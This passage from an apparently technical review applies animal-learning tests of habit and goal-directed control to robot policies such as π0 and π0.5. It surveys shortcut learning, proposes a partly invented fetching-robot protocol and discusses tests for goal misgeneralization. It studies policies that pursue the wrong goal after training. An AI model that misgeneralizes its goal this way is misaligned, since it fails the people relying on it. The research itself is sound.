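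Guidance didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right bottle, and it helped only partly when objects had moved far. In a set of Goal scenes with the old position left empty, the unguided policy reached every target moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 per cent of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres and 24 per cent of those moved farther. Guidance raised the last two figures to 100 and 50 per cent. When the researchers replaced the grounding effect with a push towards the object's true position, the arm reached 81 per cent of the farthest targets but completed only 18 per cent of those tasks.

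### How training data produce these shortcuts

LIBERO's demonstrations do little to train a policy to locate the object. Chen and colleagues explain that the arm makes nearly the same movement every time it receives a given instruction, so a policy that links the words to the movement fits the demonstrations as well as one that locates the object. Repeating the same demonstrations can't resolve this ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues trained on between 25 and 100 per cent of the original data, the success rate with swapped positions or new tasks was always at least 34 percentage points below the ordinary rate.

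Combining many datasets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes, and found little variety within each dataset and large differences between them. Laboratories tend to film a few tasks from a few viewpoints, so the background can reveal which dataset an image came from and therefore which task is likely.

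Xing and colleagues calculated how strong such a link can be. Imagine two equally large datasets that share no object positions and no camera viewpoints, and suppose that position and viewpoint are independent within each dataset. A measure called normalised mutual information is 1 if the viewpoint determines the position and 0 if it reveals nothing about it. In this case it equals

4 / (C + 4),

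where C is the sum of four entropies, one for the positions and one for the viewpoints in each dataset. Entropy measures variety in bits, so a single fixed value has an entropy of 0 and four equally likely values have an entropy of 2. If each dataset has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four of both, C is 8 and the measure falls to about 0.33. Adding positions or viewpoints that the datasets share weakens the link further.

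The effect appeared in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. In a simulated scene, the researchers asked them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three picked up a can of Coke instead, a task found only in another dataset.

Xing and colleagues then reproduced the problem with a physical arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials and often performed the task paired with that viewpoint in training. Its shortcut score, a human rating of how strongly the irrelevant viewpoint determined its choice, was 0.6. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints reduced the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75 per cent, although the new demonstrations included neither of the tested combinations. Generating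 artificial images of the original objects from the other viewpoint also helped, giving a score of 0.15 and 55 per cent success.

### Changing what the demonstrations require

The obvious remedy is to move objects during training, as with the coin in CoinRun. Chen and colleagues made new LIBERO demonstrations by mirroring or shifting the scene and changing the arm's movement to match. The instruction stayed the same, so the policy had to use the image to choose the right movement. They also trained on each original demonstration together with its altered version. The average success rate with swapped positions rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

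On a physical UR5e arm, where people recorded demonstrations in different layouts, the same approach raised successes at positions not seen in training from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials. The main models each had 400 demonstrations, so the improvement came from how Chen and colleagues chose and used the demonstrations, not from having more.

Only some kinds of variety in the training data help. In their first attempt on the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back. This changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy had trouble distinguishing the two versions. Success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The viewpoint then identified the task even more precisely, and success on new combinations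 fell to zero.

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in a wider range of decisions. Their physical robot used π0.5 to put one of six objects into one of three containers, and they tested it on 50 layouts that were not in its training data. They changed the training data in three ways. They added distracting objects to the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path. They wrote more detailed instructions that mentioned details such as an object's colour and position. They also included segments of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the arm actually did.

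| Training of π0.5 | Task success | Reached for a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 24% |

The behaviour in the last column is close to Hull's idea of a habit. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after closing its gripper, so closing can trigger lifting even if the gripper is empty. With PerturBot, the arm lifted an empty gripper much less often and still lifted secured objects in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 94 per cent for standard fine-tuning. Both checks are necessary because, without the wrist camera, the robot rarely went for the distractor but also found the instructed object in only 48 per cent of trials.

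Trained on 125 demonstrations, PerturBot matched the 48 per cent success rate of a standard policy trained on 1,000. Each policy ran the 50 test layouts once, so each success rate is uncertain by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 42 and 84 per cent.

Fixing one shortcut could make another worse. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on short directional movements, then paired its instructions with images from movements in the opposite direction. The share of movements that followed the instruction fell from 98 to 35 per cent, so the policy often followed the image instead. As a remedy, they trained the policy to connect descriptions of movements with actions before it saw any images, and mixed this with ordinary training. On physical tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time, 45 percentage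 points more than one without pretraining.

Strengthening the connection between words and actions makes sense for a policy that follows the scene, but if a policy already links object names to places, it could strengthen that link. Lin and colleagues may avoid this problem because their descriptions concern movements such as lowering or turning. But Zhang and colleagues' results for another method, APT, suggest that the problem is real. APT reached a newly requested object more often than π0.5 (50.1 per cent of episodes compared with 44.6), but a moved object less often (54.9 compared with 62.6).

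### Whether the benchmark creates the effect

Jiang and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus use scenes outside the range of the training data. A drop in success might then show only that a policy generalises poorly, not that it has memorised an object's position.

This is a good objection to relying on success rates, but it does not explain where the arms went. General failure in an unfamiliar scene would not specifically lead a policy to close its gripper at the requested object's training location. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with new requests, π0 did so in 197 of 200 episodes, even though another object was there. Pathway-Separated Guidance also more than doubled success on the Object suite without any training, so a lack of skill in unfamiliar scenes can't have been the whole problem.

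In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, blocks start in many positions during training, but the official test always uses the same ones. Jiang and colleagues ran their own test with new positions drawn from the training range. The average number of tasks that a policy called X-VLA completed in a chain of five fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and two older policies also did worse. Unfamiliar positions can't fully explain this decline, but the test did not record whether the arms went to the usual places.

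Some LIBERO-PRO scores reflect problems unrelated to memory. In six of the 20 Goal and Spatial tasks with changed positions, none of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested ever succeeded. In five of those six, π0.5 reached the target in at least 60 per cent of episodes, so something later in the task must have prevented success. A score of zero on such a task is poor evidence that the arm went to the old position.

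The effect of fine-tuning is harder to separate from that of earlier training. Chen and colleagues think the problem arises because LIBERO's narrow demonstrations let policies use instructions to retrieve movements, so training on more varied scenes should weaken it. But fine-tuning on LIBERO can't explain why π0 had already lost the ability to locate named objects, or why policies trained on Open X-Embodiment picked up the Coke can. Narrow fine-tuning probably taught π0.5 to link names with particular places, while its earlier training determined whether it could still find the objects. Blocking the pathways in π0.5 before fine-tuning would have tested this directly, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

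Newer models still have this problem. Chen and colleagues found that swapping object positions or changing the task reduced success for both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 by at least 42 percentage points in every LIBERO suite. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which also changes scenes while the robot is working, reports large weaknesses in policies that score well on ordinary tests.

The physical experiments show that the effect isn't limited to simulation, but they don't show how common it is in robots with broad training. Xing and colleagues deliberately tied each object to one viewpoint, and the UR5e result concerns positions missing from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues used more varied scenes, drawing objects and containers from a pool of 100 items so that combinations rarely repeated. Their standard policy still reached for distractors and lifted an empty gripper, but Liu and colleagues did not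 test whether it returned to an object's old position.

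## How to run the three tests on a robot policy

One robot is enough for all three tests if it is trained with two outcomes to choose between. The protocol below is a proposal, and the numbers describing the robot are invented. The robot is an arm on a wheeled base that starts from a dock facing two shelves. A cup always stands on the left shelf and a bottle on the right, each behind a curtain the robot must push aside. The written instruction is always "fetch a container", and either object earns one point. A bar blocks one shelf on half of the training trips, so the robot practises both routes.

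The instruction leaves the choice open because, if it named the cup, a robot that kept fetching cups after they became worthless might simply be following the instruction.

The robot also needs training on other errands, in which it starts from many points in the room and picks up cups, bottles, plates and bowls from many positions. These errands keep the tests within the range of the training data, as Jiang and colleagues recommend. In one of their own tests, they changed a simulated block-stacking task in three ways that were about as common in the training data as the official test conditions. Two high-scoring policies still performed well when the instruction was reversed, but did much worse when the target block stood on another block instead of the table. The fetching robot's training includes every starting point and object position, but only one version of the trip to the shelves.

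### Ways to make the cup worthless

A frozen policy can respond to the cup's loss of value only if one of its inputs indicates that loss, or if the experimenter changes its weights before freezing them. A switch to the bottle would support different conclusions depending on which method the experimenter used.

| Method | Example | What a switch to the bottle could show |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction | "Fetch the bottle" | The robot follows a new goal |
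| Goal image | A picture of the bottle on the table | The robot follows a new goal |
| Statement about the outcome | "The cup is cracked; the bottle is sound" | The choice depends on what each shelf holds and what that is worth |
| Internal state | A full battery, when the cup holds a spare one | The same, unless training linked the gauge to a direction |
| Reward training on the outcome alone | A cup in the gripper earns nothing | The same, if the robot's other abilities survive |

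The instruction "Fetch the bottle" changes the goal but not the cup's value. A policy could follow it through a stored link between the word "bottle" and the right-hand shelf, much as π0 went to the remembered place of whichever object the instruction named. The goal pairs in *EVOKE* have the same limitation, because a goal image is an instruction in the form of a picture. Both kinds of instruction are useful for checking that the robot can reach the right-hand shelf.

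The tester leaves the instruction unchanged and adds a statement about the outcome, such as "The cup is cracked and leaks; the bottle is sound." The statement mentions neither a shelf nor a movement, so to respond correctly the policy has to combine it with what it learned about where each trip leads. A policy that links object names to places might drive left just because the message contains the word "cup". To check for this, the tester can swap the two nouns, which gives a control message with the same words in which the bottle is the worthless object.

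An internal state, such as battery charge, is a closer match to hunger. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes goal-directed control as depending on the agent's motivational state, so that an animal that isn't hungry stops pursuing food. Suppose the cup holds a spare battery, the bottle holds coolant, and the policy receives a gauge reading for each. When the robot's own battery is full, the cup is of no use to it, but the bottle is as useful as before. The policy has to learn what the gauges mean somewhere other than the shelves, for instance at a table where it picks up either a battery or coolant. On the shelf trips, both gauges should read half full until the test.

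Reward training on the outcome alone most resembles making a rat ill after it eats a pellet. Away from the shelves, the experimenter places the cup or the bottle in the gripper and gives a reward of zero for the cup and one for the bottle, while the policy continues to learn. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) suggest devaluing an outcome either in a separate phase like this, without announcing the change, or by telling the agent. The separate phase does not work for a policy that learns only by imitation, because its training does not use rewards. It can also damage the policy, for example by making it less likely to grasp anything. The experimenter should therefore train a second copy in the same way but with the rewards swapped, so that the two copies differ only in which object lost its value.

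### Running the devaluation test

The experimenter freezes the weights, clears any memory between trips and draws both curtains. Each trip ends when the gripper touches a curtain, before the robot can see or collect anything. Like the extinction test in rats, this prevents a robot with a memory from learning about the cup during the test.

A separate check is needed to show that the message can affect the robot's behaviour. The experimenter puts the cup and the bottle side by side on a table, gives the same message and instruction, and alternates which object is on the left. If the robot takes the bottle from the table but still drives to the left-hand shelf as often as before, there is good reason to think that its trip is habitual. If it takes the cup from the table too, the shelf test is uninformative, because the robot may not have understood the message. The experimenter should make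 this check for every trained copy, as the snack experiments with people suggest.

To check for general damage, Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing unrelated abilities with those of a copy that did not undergo the change. For this robot, the test could be fetching a plate from the far side of the room, with and without the message about the cup. If success with plates falls from 95 to 60 per cent, a fall in cup trips may have nothing to do with the value of cups.

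The table gives invented results for two robots, each making 100 trips per message. The last column gives the devaluation index used for rats.

| Robot and message | Cup trips | Bottle trips | Neither | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cup worthless | 24 | 72 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, bottle worthless | 84 | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| B, cup worthless | 60 | 36 | 4 | −0.25 |
| B, bottle worthless | 60 | 36 | 4 | 0.25 |

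Robot B ignores the message and prefers the left-hand shelf. An experimenter who devalued only the bottle would get an index of 0.25 and might call the robot slightly goal-directed. Combining the trips from both messages removes this error, giving Robot B 96 valued and 96 devalued trips and an index of 0. Robot A has 156 valued and 36 devalued trips, so its index is (156 − 36) / 192, or about 0.63. If the trips are independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.73. With ten trips per message, the interval would be roughly three times as wide.

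Small effects are easier to detect if the robot makes each trip twice from the same starting scene, once with each message. Jiang and colleagues use a paired test of this kind to compare two policies, and it works equally well for one policy under two messages. For a single task with S scenes, it reduces to

Z = D / √[S/(S − 1) × (N − D²/S)],

where N is the number of scenes in which the message changed whether the robot went for the cup, and D is the number of changes in the expected direction minus the number in the opposite direction. Suppose that 100 scenes produce 55 cup trips when the bottle is worthless and 45 when the cup is. If 12 scenes changed as expected and 2 the other way, Z is about 2.8, well above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. If 40 changed as expected and 30 the other way, the totals are the same but Z is only 1.2.

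### Three versions of contingency degradation

Contingency degradation requires learning, and a frozen policy without memory can't learn. The experimenter must therefore use a policy that remembers earlier trips, use one that can learn from a written log, or train the policy further.

All three tests can use the same reward setup. In each round, the robot can go left, go right or stay at the dock. It finds a cup on half of its left trips and a bottle on half of its right trips, and it loses 0.1 points for every trip. In the degraded condition, a person also puts a cup on the table in half of the rounds when the robot does not go left. In the omission condition, the robot finds nothing on left trips, but the person still puts out the free cups. The table lists the average points per round.

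| Choice | Ordinary payments | Free cups | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With free cups, a left trip yields as much reward as it did before, but ΔP for cups falls from 0.5 to 0. Bottles still depend on going right. A robot sensitive to the contingency should therefore give up left trips specifically, rather than just become less active overall.

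For the memory version, the policy could be a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes recurrent agents whose choices depend on every observation, action and reward since the episode began, so they can adapt to a new task after training, with their weights fixed. The fetching policy would need its previous choice and reward as inputs, and it would need to keep its memory for a whole session instead of clearing it after each trip. The experimenter could run 40 rounds with ordinary payments and 40 with free cups, then compare the last ten rounds of each. A second frozen copy should run 80 ordinary rounds, to check whether the robot's choices drift over a long session anyway.

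A robot controlled by a language model could instead read a log of recent rounds, such as "Went left, cup found. Stayed, cup delivered." The experimenter writes the logs and so controls exactly what they contain. Each of the three logs covers ten trips to the left and ten rounds without one.

| Log | Cups on left trips | Cups in other rounds | All cups | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
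| Contingent, same payoff per trip | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Contingent, same number of cups | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

No single control log can match the degraded log in both payoff per left trip and total number of cups, because adding free cups while left trips keep their payoff always raises the total. If the robot makes fewer left trips after the degraded log than after either control log, neither the payoff per trip nor the number of cups can explain the difference by itself.

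*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) is a close precedent for the version with continued training. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. The copies had already learned to answer B, then A. One copy now received a reward 90 per cent of the time for that sequence and 10 per cent of the time for any other. The other copy was "yoked", meaning that it received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for answering B first.

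The yoked copies' rewards no longer depended on the old answer, which amounted to contingency degradation. Over eight pairs, the yoked copies gave the old answer in 634 of 4,096 plays, compared with 4,039 for the copies whose rewards still depended on it. The yoked copies mostly answered A twice, which avoided the cost. This doesn't show that the old answer was goal-directed, because each update made costly answers less likely and would have weakened a habit too.

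A fetching experiment with continued training therefore needs more than a fall in left trips. One option is to train two copies on the same recorded trips with the same number of cup rewards, but have the rewards follow left trips for only one copy. Schulz's second experiment used this design with answers written in advance, so both copies practised the same answers. However, the copies whose rewards had followed their answers later learned a new task faster. Two copies of the robot may likewise adjust at different speeds because their earlier training made one better at learning than the other, whatever kind of control they use. Schulz cleared the optimizer's running statistics before the new task, and the robot experiment should do the same, since leftover statistics can affect the size of later updates.

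Trying these versions in simulation first would be cheaper. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated arena for animal-style experiments, with buttons and reward dispensers. An experimenter could train an agent to press a button for a reward, then program a dispenser to release rewards without a press.

### Varying the start, the object and the scene

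If a robot always starts from the same pose, moving the cup can't show whether the robot is repeating a stored movement or going to a stored destination. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to change the starting pose without changing anything else.

The arm's starting pose strongly affects how well existing policies perform. When Fei and colleagues changed only the arm's initial joint angles, success fell by 45 to 88 percentage points in all ten models they tested. For π0 it fell from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent, compared with a fall to 70.4 per cent when the object layout changed. Further training on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations raised one model's success with new camera angles from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but its success with new starting poses only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. Recent policies still have this weakness. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0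 achieved 96.75 per cent success on ordinary LIBERO tasks, 94.92 per cent with changed lighting and 60.77 per cent with changed starting poses.

These success rates don't show where the arms went. A robot that repeats a movement should miss by about the distance its starting position moved, while a robot that can't adjust to the new pose should miss in no consistent direction.

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the robot's reading of its own hand position can cause such failures. They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 centimetres. They then adjusted the position reading to cancel out the change in height, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials at both new heights. It could already see the pen and make the right movements,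 but the reading had tied its behaviour to the old height. The fetching protocol could similarly shift the reading while the robot and the room stay where they are. If the gripper now misses a cup in plain view, the reading must be influencing where it goes.

The test result also depends on whether a policy outputs displacements or positions. Zhao and colleagues' policy produced displacements, such as "five centimetres forward from here". A robot that replays stored displacements from a start 40 centimetres to the right ends up 40 centimetres to the right. Other policies output positions in the room, and replaying those brings the hand to the same place from any start. Replaying a stored sequence would therefore look like response control in the first robot and place control in the second.

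For the fetching robot, the experimenter opens the curtains and blocks the right-hand shelf, so that every trip is for the cup. The experimenter then moves the dock 40 centimetres to the right and the cup 100 centimetres along its shelf, first separately and then together. These distances keep the predicted endpoints well apart and make it harder for the robot to correct its movement by sight at the end. The cup's old place should be empty on half of the trips and hold a plate on the others, because the robot may adjust its reach to whatever it finds there.

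Chen and colleagues distinguish scene changes that leave the familiar movement correct from those that require a different one. New wallpaper leaves the movement correct, so a robot that repeats it would still get the cup. A more revealing change is to use the background from another task, such as one in which the robot always fetched a plate from the far end of the same shelf. A robot that responds to the scene should then go to the plate's usual place.

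The table lists the predictions for all three tests. The first four rows concern where the gripper first closes, and the last two concern the choice between shelves.

| Change | Repeats a movement | Goes to a place | Approaches the cup by habit | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock moves 40 cm right | Closes 40 cm right of the cup | Gets the cup | Gets the cup | Gets the cup |
| Cup moves 100 cm right | Closes at the old place | Closes at the old place | Gets the cup | Gets the cup |
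| Both move | Closes 40 cm right of the old place | Closes at the old place | Gets the cup | Gets the cup |
| Background from the plate errand | Makes the plate movement, if the background triggers it | Goes to the plate's place, if the background triggers it | Gets the cup | Gets the cup |
| Cup becomes worthless | Chooses as before | Chooses as before | Chooses as before | Fetches fewer cups |
| Cups arrive free | Chooses as before | Chooses as before | Chooses as before | Fetches fewer cups, once it has learned of the change |

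The last row applies to the versions with a memory or a log. Continued training could change the behaviour in every column. Few real policies will match one column exactly, so the experimenter should report how many trips ended at each place. For example, if 30 of 50 trips end at the old place and 15 at the cup, both influences probably affect the policy, and a single label would leave one out.

### Brief training, long training and a silenced pathway

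Schulz and Scheuber have designed, but not yet run, a fuller devaluation experiment for AI agents. They want to compare weak goal-directed control and excessive habit, the two explanations of compulsive behaviour that de Wit and colleagues considered.

In this design, two identical copies of an agent learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, but one trains for much longer than the other, which trains only briefly. The experimenter then devalues an outcome and tests both copies without feedback. A further test measures whether each copy has learned which response earns which outcome. Finally, the experimenter silences the pathway that links the cue directly to the response and repeats the devaluation test. The explanations predict different results for every measurement.

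| Measurement | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training length | Insensitive to devaluation after brief and long training | Insensitive only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Still insensitive | Sensitive again |

Unlike a rat, a language model is trained on text that describes habits, so it might persist after long training on the task because the text leads one to expect persistence. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which has no training on the task but is given a description of the training history. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. If the told copy adjusts, the result counts only if a test on another task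 has shown that the model can use such descriptions.

They put the most weight on silencing. The agent receives the same input before and after silencing, so its knowledge of what people write about habits can't explain a change in its behaviour. But the experimenter must be able to tell the agent's habitual parts from its goal-directed parts.

On the fetching robot, the experimenter could save one copy of the policy after 2,000 shelf trips and another after 50,000, as long as both fetch equally reliably. Testing outcome knowledge is harder, because a policy that outputs only movements can't answer questions. The experimenter could instead have the robot practice returning plates and bowls, then hand it a cup or a bottle and ask it to put the object back where it belongs. Returning the cup to the left shelf would show that the robot has stored where cups belong, though it might not use that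 information when fetching one.

Silencing would be fairly simple in a robot like Han and colleagues', which was built with a separate habitual component. In a VLA, the experimenter would first have to find which connections carry the influence of the familiar room. The direct pathway that Zhang and colleagues blocked in π0.5 carries the instruction, but the fetching robot's instruction never changes, so a different pathway may trigger its behavior. A broad intervention can also disrupt more than the habit. Chen and colleagues replaced the internal record of scene and instruction that π0.5 uses to produce movements with a record from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts with the replacement and in none without it, but it completed neither task. The experimenter therefore has to check for general damage after silencing too, and compare the results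 with those from blocking an equally large set of unrelated connections.

### Movements that the robot carries out without looking

A robot can look habitual because it acts for a while without taking in anything new. According to *PAIR* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight movements before it plans again. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 to predict ten movements and carry out five, and reduced SmolVLA's usual 50 to ten. If the fetching robot makes ten movements a second and carries them out in chunks of 50, a message that arrives one second into a chunk can't affect it for another four seconds. By then the robot may have reached the left-hand curtain, whether its control was habitual or goal-directed.

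The experimenter should give the message before the robot plans its first movement. They should also repeat the test with shorter chunks, after checking that the robot still fetches reliably with them. If the robot becomes sensitive to devaluation only with shorter chunks, which make it look more often, then the longer chunks caused its earlier insensitivity.

Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) propose a similar account of animal habits in *Habits as action sequences*. In their account, practice joins separate actions into a sequence. A goal-directed planner chooses the sequence for its final outcome, and its actions then run without further decisions. Because the planner does not evaluate the intermediate steps, changing the value of something within the sequence does not affect the choice.

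In a test of this idea, 15 people each made 270 pairs of choices. The first choice usually led to one of two slot machines, but on about 30 per cent of trials it led to the other. The second choice was which arm of the machine to pull. First choices depended on how valuable each machine had become, so they were goal-directed. But when people had just won and repeated their first choice, they also tended to repeat the second, even if they had arrived at the other machine. They did not do this when they changed their first choice, which suggests that they selected both actions as a unit.

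This account makes a different prediction from model-free learning, in which devaluing an outcome doesn't immediately change a habitual action, wherever in the task the outcome comes. Suppose the fetching robot also learns to pick up a lid on its way to the cup. If it has joined the actions into a sequence, it might keep collecting lids after they become worthless, but abandon the whole trip when the cup becomes worthless. A model-free robot would keep collecting either object until it had done so several times after the object became worthless.

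Chunks in a VLA are only partly like these sequences. In Dezfouli and colleagues' account, practice produces the sequence, and they present evidence that a long period without reward can restore goal-directed control, perhaps by breaking the sequence up. In a VLA, an engineer sets how many movements the robot carries out before the policy uses a new image, and can change that number without retraining. The policy also generates each chunk from the current image and instruction, so it can still produce a different chunk each time, even when the chunk length is fixed.

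### Inability and trained cues

A robot may also return to the left shelf because it can't do anything else. For every changed condition, the experimenter should ask for the bottle by name, or block the left shelf, and confirm that the robot can complete the other trip. If it can't, the failure shows a limit on its skill, and its devaluation result should not count as evidence of a habit. But the guidance experiments with π0.5 showed that returning to a familiar place does not prove that a robot is unable to go elsewhere.

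People may have to judge from video whether a failed trip followed an old pattern or had no clear aim. Chen and colleagues had a second person independently label 117 of their 381 robot attempts. Agreement on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People labelling videos of the fetching robot should not know which message it received.

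The opposite error is to mistake a habitual response to a trained cue for goal-directed control. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, a psychological state or a current goal can trigger a simulated person's habits, as can something in view. A robot's battery reading could also trigger a habit. If the robot often turned right in training when its battery was full, a full battery may now trigger the turn without the policy estimating the value of a spare battery.

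Exchanging the objects is one way to detect such a cue. The experimenter puts the cup on the right shelf and the bottle on the left, opens the curtains and tells the robot that the cup is cracked. A policy that has linked the message to turning right will fetch the worthless cup, while one that combines the message with what it sees will go left for the bottle. Before this test, the robot should show that it can fetch both objects from their new shelves.

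A policy might still pass by following a broader rule, such as approaching whichever object is not described as cracked. The training data should therefore never include messages that devalue the cup or the bottle, though it can include such messages about plates and bowls on other errands. The test should also use reasons that did not appear in training. If the robot has only read about cracks and leaks, the experimenter could tell it that the kitchen already has forty clean cups and no bottles.

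## What the tests imply for goal misgeneralization

A robot that keeps driving to the left end of the shelf after the cup has moved may have the wrong goal and be trying to reach that spot. It may instead have a location-bound habit and go there regardless of the spot's value. Or it may have lost an ability and be unable to find or reach the cup anywhere else. Goal misgeneralization researchers and psychologists who study animal learning use different tests to decide between these explanations, and the tests can give conflicting results for the same policy.

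### Agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* formally defines a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the pursuit of some reward explains its movements better than a fixed way of reacting does. The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by what it optimizes. That paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a system either mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

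Let τ be a trajectory, meaning everything the policy observed and did on one attempt. The test averages over many possible reward functions R and many possible devices d, each with a prior weight η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over reward functions

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over devices

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)].

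The definition applies when the reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. The same calculation can then rank the reward functions to estimate what the policy is pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were each accessible square and the true goal, wherever it was on that attempt. They assumed that an agent usually takes one of the best moves towards its goal but errs at some unknown rate. A device could react only to the type of square in front of it: empty, wall, start or goal. A script rather than a trained network produced the trajectories.

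| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorised one route but starts elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers mean a better explanation. For the policy that goes to the old location, the difference is 15.9, so the agent explanation makes its trajectories e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable as the device explanation does. For the memorised route, the device explanation scores 3 lower, which gives the agent explanation a probability of 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. The reported 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 rather than 3, which can be explained by the rounding of 72 and 69 to whole numbers.

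The memorised route is a weaker test than it seems, because from its new start the script moved at random for 50 steps and followed the old route only if it happened to cross it. Random wandering alone gets a similar result: Orseau and colleagues found a probability of 0.08 that a random 100-step trajectory came from an agent. The gridworld results therefore show that the test can distinguish an orderly trip from wandering, but not how it would classify a policy that competently repeats a stored movement from a new start, as a response learner does in the plus-shaped maze.

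Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical as environments get larger. They did the calculation only for the gridworld, not for the agents that ran past the coin or the cheese.

### A habit that the test calls an agent

Suppose a policy for this grid is a table with one movement for each of the 400 squares, and each movement follows a shortest route to the corner where the goal used to be. After the goal moves, this policy produces the same kind of trajectory as in the second row above, so the test classifies it as an agent. But the table doesn't represent the goal or the corner's value.

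Suppose there is also a lamp, visible from every square, that turns red when a destination is worthless. On other errands, the policy has learned to skip destinations when the lamp is red, so it can see the lamp and respond to it. On trips to the corner, it uses the table, whose entries are the same whatever the lamp's colour. If it makes all 100 trips with the lamp off and all 100 with the lamp red, the devaluation test identifies a location-bound habit.

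Adding devices that look up each move in a table of positions would not change the verdict, even though none of the devices used could detect its own position and so none could represent a habit of going to a place. Consider a 20-step trip along a corridor, with only one best move at each step. If all tables are equally likely beforehand, the entry for each new square has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the observed move, so −log p is 20 × log 4, or 27.7. For the agent explanation, −log p is about log 401 + log 21, or 9.0, where the first term covers the choice of one goal out of 401 and the second covers the unknown error rate. The agent explanation has the lower −log p because a single goal square predicts all 20 moves.

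The test therefore favours the shorter description, whether or not it matches how the policy works internally. Orseau and colleagues accept this, noting that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can be entirely reactive and still be easiest to describe as trying to win. They present their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's assumptions.

The test can also make the opposite mistake and classify a goal-directed system as a device. When a simulated object ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device explanation, which scored 18.01 against 37.48 for the agent explanation. The only candidate goals were four coloured balloons. A guard robot that circled a warehouse to protect the stock, and would stop if the warehouse were empty, would get the same verdict because patrolling was not a candidate goal.

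The criteria for goal-directed control from animal learning depend on what the policy would do if something changed, such as the value of an outcome. Reaching the same place from many starting points isn't enough to meet them, because the policy might still go there if the place lost its value.

In AI research, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar objection to the agents-and-devices test. Because the test considers only what a system does, it could mistake a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly for an agent trying to block the water. The paper instead proposes that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses between left and right, and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability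 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the mouse slipped three quarters of the time instead, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that learned of the change and still chose right would not meet the paper's criterion for an agent.

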